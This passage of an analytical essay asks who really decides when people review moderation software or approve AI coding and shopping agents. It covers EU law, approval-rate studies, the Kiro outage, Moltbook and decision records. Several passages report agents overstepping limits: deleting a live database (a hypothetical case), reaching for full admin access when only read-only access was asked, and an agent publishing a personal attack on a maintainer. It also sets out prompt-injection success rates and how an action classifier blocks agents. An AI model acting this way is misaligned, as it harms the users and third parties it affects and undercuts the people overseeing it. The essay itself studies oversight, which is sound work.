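A wrong label in the database mostly misleads researchers and regulators. But two other parts of EU law give users rights that depend on whether a person took part in a decision.

The DSA allows platforms to automate the first decision completely and requires people only at the appeal stage, so a user who does not appeal may never have a person look at their case. Users can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and under Article 20(6) the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" could mean that a person reads every complaint, or that staff oversee software that drafts the replies. The legal scholars Griffin and Stallman favour a version of the second reading, in which knowledgeable staff oversee and improve the system as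 a whole, over employing many individual reviewers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also applies to the first decision. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Suspending the account of someone who earns a living from it would probably be significant enough, but hiding one comment might not be.

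A platform might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person click "confirm". Courts have responded to such arrangements in two ways, and neither leading case involved social media.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The bank could say that its own staff had made the decision, and the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have to explain it because it would not count as having decided anything.

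Applied to moderation, this reasoning could treat a classifier's score as the decision even though a reviewer pressed the button. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, recognises in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that removing illegal content can involve processing personal data. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, the draft treats Article 22 of the GDPR as applying when a person draws strongly on an algorithm's recommendation to remove content. A summary by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini's *EDPB Issues First Guidelines on the Interplay Between the Digital Services Act* (2025), refers to removals and suspensions "without meaningful human review".

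Courts may not extend SCHUFA so far. The gap in that case arose because the agency and the bank were separate companies. A platform normally runs the classifier and is also responsible for the reviewers, so a user can demand an explanation from the same company whether the classifier or a reviewer decided. The ruling also gives no figure for how much reliance is "strong". A reviewer who looks at the post and then follows the software because it is usually right relies on it differently from one who follows it without looking, even if both remove the same posts.

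In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the role of the staff in Kraków who made the decisions was not much more than symbolic. The drivers had no chance to give their side, and Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. In the Ola case, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to the company's use of fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles.

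The Amsterdam approach is probably more useful for moderation because it focuses on what the reviewer did. A court could ask whether the reviewer saw the whole post, understood its language, had enough time and was free to disagree. In the case of the photograph with 8,000 copies, the review of the first post might pass every test, but nobody reviewed the other posts. This suggests that those removals should count as solely automated under Article 22, at least where context mattered.

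Later rulings have extended both lines of cases. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, which had secretly reduced the visibility of a Dutch user's account after its software misread a post about EU plans to combat child abuse material. The effect was significant partly because the user relied on the account for work. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

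These rulings may give platforms a reason to be careful when filling in the database form. Marking a decision "fully automated" comes close to admitting that one of Article 22's conditions is met, whereas "partially automated" leaves room for argument. No public evidence shows that Meta uses "partially automated" for this reason, but the possible incentive makes the label a poor guide to whether a person took part in any sense that a court would accept.

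### How often do reviewers defer?

Whether human review of posts is real or nominal depends partly on facts about which the platforms have published little. The best-known figures on review times and agreement come from other fields.

The most extreme example comes from American health insurance. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, and their signatures added almost nothing to the software's findings.

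A review's length is informative only in relation to what the reviewer had to consider. Two seconds may be enough to recognise a pornographic photograph, but not to judge whether a politician's speech in Urdu is incitement.

Agreement rates are also easy to misread. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level that the software proposes, but a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the proposed level in 95% of cases. That rate might mean that officers defer to the software, or that the software is usually right.

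The rate at which reviewers agree with the software cannot alone show who is deciding. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, of which 950 break the rules and 50 do not. One team of reviewers examines the posts carefully and rejects exactly the 50 wrong flags. Another team is bored and rejects 50 flags at random, which on average correctly clears only two or three posts. Both teams agree with the software 95% of the time. The platform could tell them apart by slipping in posts that it knows the software has flagged wrongly and counting how many the reviewers catch.

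Some evidence also suggests that moderators don't simply defer to the software. In 2019, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied Reddit's Automoderator, a tool that applies moderators' rules to new posts. They found that its mistakes created extra work for volunteer moderators, who had to correct them and answer users' complaints. But those volunteers had written many of the rules and knew their communities. A contractor who reviews strangers' posts all day under someone else's rules may have less reason to challenge the software and less of the knowledge needed to do so.

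Appeals are another indirect measure. PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies DSA compliance for marketers* reports that the Commission has cited a 35% success rate for users who appealed to have content restored. This rate probably overstates how often moderation goes wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. It also doesn't show whether software or a person made the original mistakes.

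### What human review would cost

Platforms reply that they cannot have a person review everything, and for posts in general this is true. Software screens far more content than it removes. People would also take longer, which matters when a video of an attack is spreading. Reviewing violent and sexual material all day can traumatise reviewers, so sending them more of it risks harming them as well as costing more money.

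The argument is weaker for the posts that platforms actually restrict. The eight platforms in the 2026 audit filed 630 million statements in six months. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 5.3 million hours, or roughly 5,800 people working 900 hours each. At three minutes each, it would take about 35,000 people. YouTube alone reported 6,024 moderators whose work did not depend on a particular language, so a 30-second review of every restriction in the EU would be expensive but possible. However, quick reviews by tired people who have already seen the software's verdict are the most likely to become nominal.

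Even genuine human review is unreliable. In the Pakistani case, two reviewers saw the same video and reached opposite conclusions. Software tends to treat identical posts the same way, though it can repeat one mistake on an enormous scale. *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*, a trade press summary from Mondaq, reports the EDPB's warning that even a small error rate can affect tens of thousands of users on the largest platforms.

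People who make mistakes can still be worth involving, because their mistakes may differ from the software's. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer human moderators and relied more on automation. Wrongful removals and appeals then increased, according to the Commission's assessment of the planned DSA. Reviewers had evidently been catching some errors that the software missed.

Companies also partly choose how much to automate. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated tools in the United States and more on its users, although it had as many posts to moderate as before. Scale limits how many posts people can review, but a company still chooses which ones.

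Some choices would use reviewers' time much better than others. If three people each spent five minutes reviewing the photograph before the software removed its 8,000 copies, they would spend 15 minutes in total, or about a tenth of a second per removal. They could also decide whether the photograph is unacceptable everywhere or only in certain posts, and the software could then send copies with unfamiliar captions back to a person.

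## Who decides when a person approves an AI agent's action?

Someone who approves an AI agent's action has to judge something that has not happened yet, often from one line of text on a screen, whereas a moderator judges a post that already exists. The approval is also rarely that person's only contribution, and their earlier choices about the agent's goal, access and permissions may have affected the outcome more.

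### From goal to action

Coding agents are a useful example because the AI company Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise one of them, Claude Code. A person types a goal, such as "fix the login page". The agent reads the relevant files, forms a plan and may ask the person to approve it. It then calls tools, programs that let it run commands, edit files or search the web. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next, and continues until it has finished or needs something from the person.

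When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the agent's default was to ask before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Human choices enter at other points too:

| Stage | What the person chooses | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Accounts and data the agent can reach, instructions in its configuration files | How to apply those instructions to new cases |
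| Standing permissions | Kinds of command that need no prompt | Which of those commands to run |
| Goal | The wording | What the wording means in practice |
| Plan | Whether to accept, change or reject it | The steps, and how to carry out each one |
| Permission prompt | Whether to allow or refuse a command | The command it proposes |
| Work in progress | Whether to watch and interrupt | The next step after each result |

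Standing permissions are easy to forget. A user who once allowed all Python commands has in effect allowed almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or change a database. If a script does damage six months later, the settings will show that the user permitted it, even though the user never saw the script.

A newer arrangement removes most approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on three of its subscription plans have used a classifier by default since 14 August. The classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions one by one again. Users can change the default, but Anthropic has chosen how often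 to ask those who don't.

Strangers can also influence the agent through prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to redirect any agent that reads it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, these attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review on, and in none of 720 attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode. When an attack succeeds, the attacker has chosen the harmful action, even if the user clicked "allow".

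### "Clean up the database"

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to speed up an online shop. The agent finds thousands of old test orders and proposes three steps: add an index, clean up the database and restart the site. The developer takes "clean up" to mean removing the test orders, and approves the plan. The agent tries to remove them but gets errors because other records refer to those orders. It then chooses a command that deletes the whole database and creates an empty one, and runs it from a Python script. No prompt appears because the developer had allowed Python commands months earlier. The database is the live one, so the command deletes every customer's order.

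The developer approved a step called "clean up the database", but the agent chose the deletion and carried it out. The developer could have prevented the loss by giving the agent a more precise goal, a narrower permission, or access only to a copy of the database. Someone reading only the plan might conclude that the developer approved the deletion, and someone reading only the command log might conclude that the agent acted alone.

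A permission prompt would have helped only if it showed enough about the action. If it showed only the file name "cleanup.py", the developer would not have known what the file does. If it showed the full deletion command, the developer would at least have knowingly approved a deletion. But the developer could not have told from the command alone whether the database was live or a test copy, whether a recent backup existed, or that the agent had first tried something gentler. A developer who believed the agent was working on a test copy would have approved the command without realizing that it would delete the live database.

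It seems fair to treat an approval as a decision about an action only if the person could have foreseen the action's main effect from what was on the screen and what they already knew. If the test were what they actually foresaw, people could escape responsibility by not reading. By this test, the developer who saw the full command made a careless decision to delete a database. The developer who approved only the plan decided to let the agent work on live data without asking, but did not decide to delete the database.

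Agents sometimes choose means that go well beyond the request. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, but the classifier blocked it. Anthropic now also shows the classifier whether a user has unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. A human approver would benefit from the same information.

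### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. According to the study, part of the change may reflect users adjusting a default that required manual approval.

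In the spring, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of permission prompts that users approve at 93%. The August figures are higher, and cover other kinds of approval too:

| Measure for Claude Code, mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
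| Users who have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

These figures describe one company's product, and most of its users write software. People may supervise a shopping agent quite differently.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. Suppose an agent runs 800 commands under standing permissions and asks the user about another 200, and the user approves 194 of those. The approval rate is 97%, but the user has considered at most a fifth of the commands.

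### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate could mean that users click without reading, or that nearly everything the agent proposes is harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show who is deciding, just as moderators' rate of agreement with software doesn't. Dangerous commands are also so rare that users could approve all of them and barely change the rate.

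A better test is to plant a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

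Having both checks would have added little. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a change to its product. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. The drop suggests that a recorded approval is weaker evidence of a considered decision when it comes after dozens of others. A tester who approved the command might still have read it and failed to see the danger.

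Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People reject plans far more often than commands, perhaps because a plan concerns what they want, which they know well. Some rejections are probably requests for changes rather than objections to a danger. Still, the difference is a reason to have people focus on plans and let software check individual commands. Reviewing the plan isn't enough by itself, though. In the database example, the developer approved a reasonable plan, and the damage came from how the agent carried out one step.

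### The Kiro outage

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, a coding agent the company makes. In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. In the *Financial Times* report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

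Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) gave too much access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers inquired about it. The company also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

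Amazon's account of the December incident is mostly compatible with the newspaper's. The newspaper's sources said Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon does not deny this in its statement, but explains why the deletion was possible. Two people normally have to approve such changes, but this engineer had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

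Amazon also called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. That would be convincing if an engineer doing the same job by hand had been about as likely to delete the environment. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the error, but points out that no person did. Somebody always gives an agent its access, so if excessive access is enough to make an incident "user error", almost nothing an agent does could count as the agent's error. Amazon later gave a similar explanation for an incident on its shopping site that involved AI tools.

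Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the engineer saw the proposed deletion before Kiro ran it, and this is the most useful missing fact. If the engineer did see it, the human error included a judgement about that action. If Kiro was acting under a standing permission, the human error came earlier, when someone set up the role. Managers had also set a target of 80% weekly use for the company's AI coding tools, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. This may have affected how readily engineers gave Kiro the job.

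Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. The real benefit may be larger, because a colleague reviewing one change to a live system would probably be more careful than a tester responding to a fiftieth prompt.

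### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and its maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping". Some observers doubted that an agent was responsible. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

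In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh took it as evident that an AI had written and uploaded the text, and considered two explanations. A person might have ordered the attack, or told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have acted unprompted because of its "soul document", a file that describes an agent's personality in OpenClaw, the open-source system that ran it. The default version encourages agents to "have opinions" and to update the file themselves, so a line in it doesn't prove that a person chose it.

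Shambaugh argued that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. A commenter on his blog objected that it matters a great deal, since people can order an attack and then present it as a software error. Both have a point, since the danger to future targets may be similar, but the operator's responsibility differs. An operator who ordered the attack used the agent to harass someone, while one who didn't could instead be accused of leaving it unsupervised.

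The operator then came forward anonymously in a statement quoted in Shambaugh's later Shamblog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator described the project as a "social experiment" and said they had neither instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh nor reviewed the post. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". As written, this is an admission, but the operator probably left out a "not", since the sentence stands between two denials.

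This account is open to doubt, since an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their role. But even by their own account, the operator made several important choices. They gave the agent a website, told it to blog often and document its dealings with other programmers, and told it to stop asking them how to respond. Those instructions made a post about the rejection quite likely, though a personal attack was harder to foresee. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

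The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator did not explain why. The operator could have stopped it during those days, regardless of who chose to publish the attack, so the agent's continued operation is easier to attribute than the attack itself.

### People behind supposed agents

People can also credit an agent with something a person did. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and drew worldwide attention when its accounts discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an assessment that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments, and that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. A flaw in the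 site also let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. On Moltbook, OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals of at least four hours to read the site and perhaps post, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore treated regular posting as a sign that an agent was running by itself, and irregular posting as a sign of human influence.

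Li measured each account's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of about 0.16. An account with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.3 and 7.4 hours has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.2. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

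The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over 14 days. About 82% of the accounts had fewer than the five posts needed for a classification. Of the other 9,838, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between.

The main weakness is that agents can post irregularly without any human help. *Autoreflection* (2026), a critique of the method, notes that an agent may wake and choose not to post, or miss a cycle because someone's laptop has shut down. In a simple model where an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts each time with probability p, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at a quarter of its wakings scores about 0.87, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. A selective agent could therefore run entirely by itself and not count as autonomous, and a long outage could push its score above 1.0.

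Other data from Moltbook also show that irregular activity can be automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the site's most active agents and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals. Yet their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person could type. The study covered comments as well as posts, so it isn't an exact test of Li's method.

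Li had no accounts known to be human-directed or autonomous to check the labels against, so the main check was a shutdown after the security breach. Li says it lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The site then reset every agent's log-in credentials. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li attributes to people having to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% over the first few days, and explains that scheduled agents returned before people did because they needed no manual reconnection. Both figures may be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the method.

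Li also traced six viral themes, including Crustafarianism, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But timing could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). People may well have started these themes, but the timing data are only weak evidence of it.

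Even a perfect measure of timing would show only what triggered a post, not who chose its content. A person can write a sales pitch into an agent's instructions and have the agent post it every four hours. Li found that four accounts produced about 32% of the collected comments, nearly all on one day and often seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running the accounts with scripts. If that is right, a person chose the campaign and software carried it out, so neither "human" nor "autonomous" describes the comments well.

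### Signing for a purchase

There would be no need to guess from timing if agents carried proof of what a person had authorised. Such proof is more practical for shopping than for most tasks, because a buyer can specify the shop, the item and the price in advance. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. It released the current version, 0.2, in 2026 with support for purchases made while the buyer is away.

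AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* is built on "mandates", which are digitally signed permissions. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the basket's contents. The buyer then sees the final basket on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter. After a check such as a fingerprint scan, the buyer's key signs the closed mandates.

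If the buyer will be away, they sign open mandates first. These might list acceptable items, approved shops and a budget. They also contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies receive both sets and check that the purchase is within the limits.

| | Buyer present | Buyer away |
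|---|---|---|
| What the buyer signs | The final basket and payment | Limits on a future purchase |
| What the agent adds | A proposed basket | The choice of purchase and its own signature |
| How the record shows this | The buyer's key signed the closed mandates | The agent's key signed the closed mandates, and the buyer's key signed the open ones |

Suppose a parent signs an open mandate letting an agent buy any of three children's bicycles under $150, and the agent buys the green one. The record shows that the parent permitted all three and that the agent chose the green one. If the agent had bought a $200 bicycle, the shop's check should have stopped the sale, and the mandates would show that the purchase exceeded the parent's limits.

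The signatures are less helpful if the agent misunderstood the request. The agent drafts the mandate, so if the parent asked for a bicycle with a helmet and the agent left out the helmet, the parent may sign without noticing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy before the buyer leaves. A shop that is unsure can also ask the buyer to return and approve the final basket. Like a permission prompt, both safeguards depend on the buyer reading the screen.

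AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the buyer's. The record then contains the company's assurance that the buyer approved, which is weaker evidence if the company is a party to the dispute. An investigator would need to know whose key was used before concluding that the buyer was present.

Card payments do not yet routinely include this kind of proof. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is working on specifications based on AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments for comment. As of October 2026, merchants, card issuers and networks did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic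 Payments* (2026). A bank that receives a complaint about an agent's purchase may therefore see that the card was charged, but not whether the customer chose the item, set a limit or was present.

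## What must a record contain to show who decided?

Most computer logs, like a bank's record of an agent's purchase, show what happened more clearly than who decided it. In the invented case of the agent that deleted a shop's database, a log might show only that a script ran under the developer's account and finished without errors.

Ordinary logs often omit what the person saw, which is all they had to judge by. If a log omits the options on offer, a reader can't tell whether someone who answered "yes" could have answered "unsure". A log may show which account ran a command but not who had the authority to permit it, or when they gave permission. Logs rarely show whether the software would have acted the same way whatever the person answered.

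A decision record lets an outsider reconstruct who or what decided, on what information and with what authority. Vehicle rules already require some parts of such a record, but mostly for crashes.

### What vehicle rules require

Between 22 and 26 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses and lorries, according to the online catalogue GlobalAutoRegs. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving to make safety-relevant data available for oversight. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road. Such records matter more when rules set few numerical limits on driving. The law firm Sidley notes that a draft companion regulation contained no objective and quantitative performance requirements.

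According to GlobalAutoRegs, the storage system keeps two kinds of data. It logs the times of events such as someone switching the ADS on or off, the car leaving the conditions it can handle, or a fallback response. Around triggers such as collisions, it also stores a continuous series of measurements, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the responsible working group agreed in April 2026 to require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The forum made further changes to the recording requirements before the vote, so the final details may differ.

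An older device, the event data recorder, stores data on how a vehicle moved around the time of a crash. UN rules already cover these recorders, including those in heavy vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the next stage of that work for March 2027. The data help investigators reconstruct a crash, but a sudden drop in speed doesn't by itself show whether a person or software applied the brakes.

California's 2026 rules require a data recorder separate from any other the law requires. According to the California DMV, it must store sensor data for every function the automated driving system (ADS) controls, covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode. The company must keep the data for three years after the collision. The department can also request the steering and braking commands the ADS issued, and video showing which objects it was tracking. These records would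 help establish how the software interpreted the scene, but not what a remote worker told it.

The department can also ask about incidents without a collision, including traffic violations. It can request video, the software version and all contributing factors, among other things. A company must make a good-faith effort to answer, and the department can suspend the company's permit if it fails to respond or sends misleading information. But the company may no longer have the data, because the three-year rule applies only to collisions.

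| | UN data storage system | California's recorder | California, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed events, with fuller data around collisions and similar triggers | A collision in autonomous mode | An incident such as a traffic violation |
| Period | 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 after it, for images, under the April proposal | At least 30 seconds before | Depends on the request |
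| Sensor data or images | Yes | Sensor data | Photographs and video |
| Question to a remote worker, and the answer | Not named | Not named | Not named, but the department could ask |

The Austin exchange would have fallen outside most of these requirements, even if they had all applied in Texas that January. The Waymo car hit nothing, and its ADS was presumably on throughout. The UN system might have stored almost nothing about the car sending its question, receiving a wrong answer and driving on.

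Recording near misses would help only a little. In autumn 2025, GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* listed a European Commission proposal for a recording trigger based on "time to collision", along with a position paper on it from carmakers and parts suppliers. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the car's closing speed. The Waymo car stood still and then drove past the bus in another lane. It was probably never on course to hit anything, so this trigger would have fired only if a child had stepped out. The exchange with the remote worker would have been a better trigger, because it occurs whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards.

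California requires companies to keep a current list of the requests each remote worker is certified to handle, according to the California DMV. Companies must also describe to the department what data their workers receive, and the average and maximum delay. These records show who was qualified to answer and what workers generally see, but not who answered a particular question or what was on that person's screen.

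Of California's reporting requirements, the one for immobilised cars comes closest to covering who acted. A company must state what it tried first and how the car left the lane, for example whether a remote driver drove it or a remote assistant's command moved it. The mention of a remote assistant is odd, because California's definition of an immobilisation seems to exclude cars that an assistant gets moving again.

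California now collects less information about who decided. It replaced its disengagement reports, which had a field for the party that initiated each disengagement, with reports on system failures that have no such field. A superseded draft from the California DMV would have required companies to classify separately the cases in which a remote worker intervened without a request from the car.

### Ten questions for a record

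Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from the premise that a record should let someone who was not there explain the decision, see how far they can rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and argues that a record that leaves any question unanswered would fail at least one use.

Brandes tested the questions on the statements of reasons that platforms file under the DSA, grading the official form and one real statement from each of 25 platforms.

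| Question | Can the form carry the answer? | Statements with a full answer, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | In part | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, where, and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
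| What does the result not establish? | In part | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements did not explain this anywhere in their free text. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through, the number rises to 24. Brandes points out that requiring a field does not guarantee an answer. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision so that it could upload the statement.

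The perfect score for "who or what decided?" overstates how much the form shows. Brandes first graded the form's answer as partial, then raised the grade because the platform's name is enough under the paper's own record format. Users can learn from the name which company to complain to, but not how a reviewer and a classifier divided the decision. The form's automation field adds little, as Meta's use of "partially automated" illustrates. A record for a system that mixes people and software needs to show which options a person had and what the software would have done without that person, but none of the ten questions covers either directly.

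Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record: whether it has the right form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Automatic checks can establish only the first. The basic validator for Brandes's own format accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. In tests, it rejected all 51 records that lacked a required section but none of the 113 with subtler defects. Brandes points out that this pattern follows from how the tests were designed, so it does not show how often real records would fail.

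Two invented records illustrate the other limits. In one, Brandes rewrote a disagreement among people labelling data so that they appeared unanimous. The false record passed every automatic check, including stricter ones that Brandes had added, because only a comparison with other evidence could expose it. The other was an honest record of a bad decision. A system had applied a rule to a change made before a medical study began, although the rule was for changes made after the study began. The record included both dates, so a reader could find the mistake. Honest records of the wrong "No" in Austin would be useful for the same reason.

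Drawing partly on administrative law, Brandes wants the record made when the decision is made. In 2020 the US Supreme Court restated that courts should judge an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time, because reasons supplied later may be rationalisations. One of Brandes's checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. Remote assistance workers handle many requests in a shift, so even an hour's delay may be too long, and the system should save the record during the exchange.

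The evidence for the ten questions is thin. Brandes wrote the questions, the record format and the invented records, and nobody has tested whether readers do better with such records than with ordinary ones. A language model graded the 25 statements, and only Brandes checked its grades. The sample is tiny next to the more than 4.7 billion statements in the database. The gaps in the form are well established, because anyone can read its list of fields, but it is much less certain how often platforms leave those gaps unfilled.

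Such records could matter beyond moderation. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also requires logging, and its Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems to an explanation of the system's role. A company can hardly explain that role truthfully in a particular case unless it recorded what the software and the person each did.

### Following a decision backwards

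A provenance graph shows how answers depend on one another, which a list of them does not. It links data to the actions that used or produced them, and those actions to the people or software responsible. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published a common model for such graphs, called PROV, in 2013.

A simple graph of the Austin exchange would start with the car's sensor data, which the ADS used to produce a question. A worker in Novi answered "No", based on the question and whatever images reached the screen. The ADS then apparently used that answer, perhaps with newer sensor data, to produce the command to move. An investigator could start from the command and follow the links back to the answer, the images and the software release. Further links could lead to the people who wrote the question and approved the rule for handling replies.

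The graph would also show when two checks have the same source. If the worker relied mainly on the 3D picture instead of the camera video, the links from both the question and the answer would lead back to the car's perception software.

The record also needs an entry for what the software would have done if the answer had been different, because a link from the answer to the command doesn't show that a different answer would have kept the car still.

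### A record for the Austin exchange

The public entries in this table come from the NTSB. The hypothetical ones are invented examples of what Waymo's systems could store, and nothing suggests that the real values were similar.

| Field | Entry | Status | Dispute it would help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
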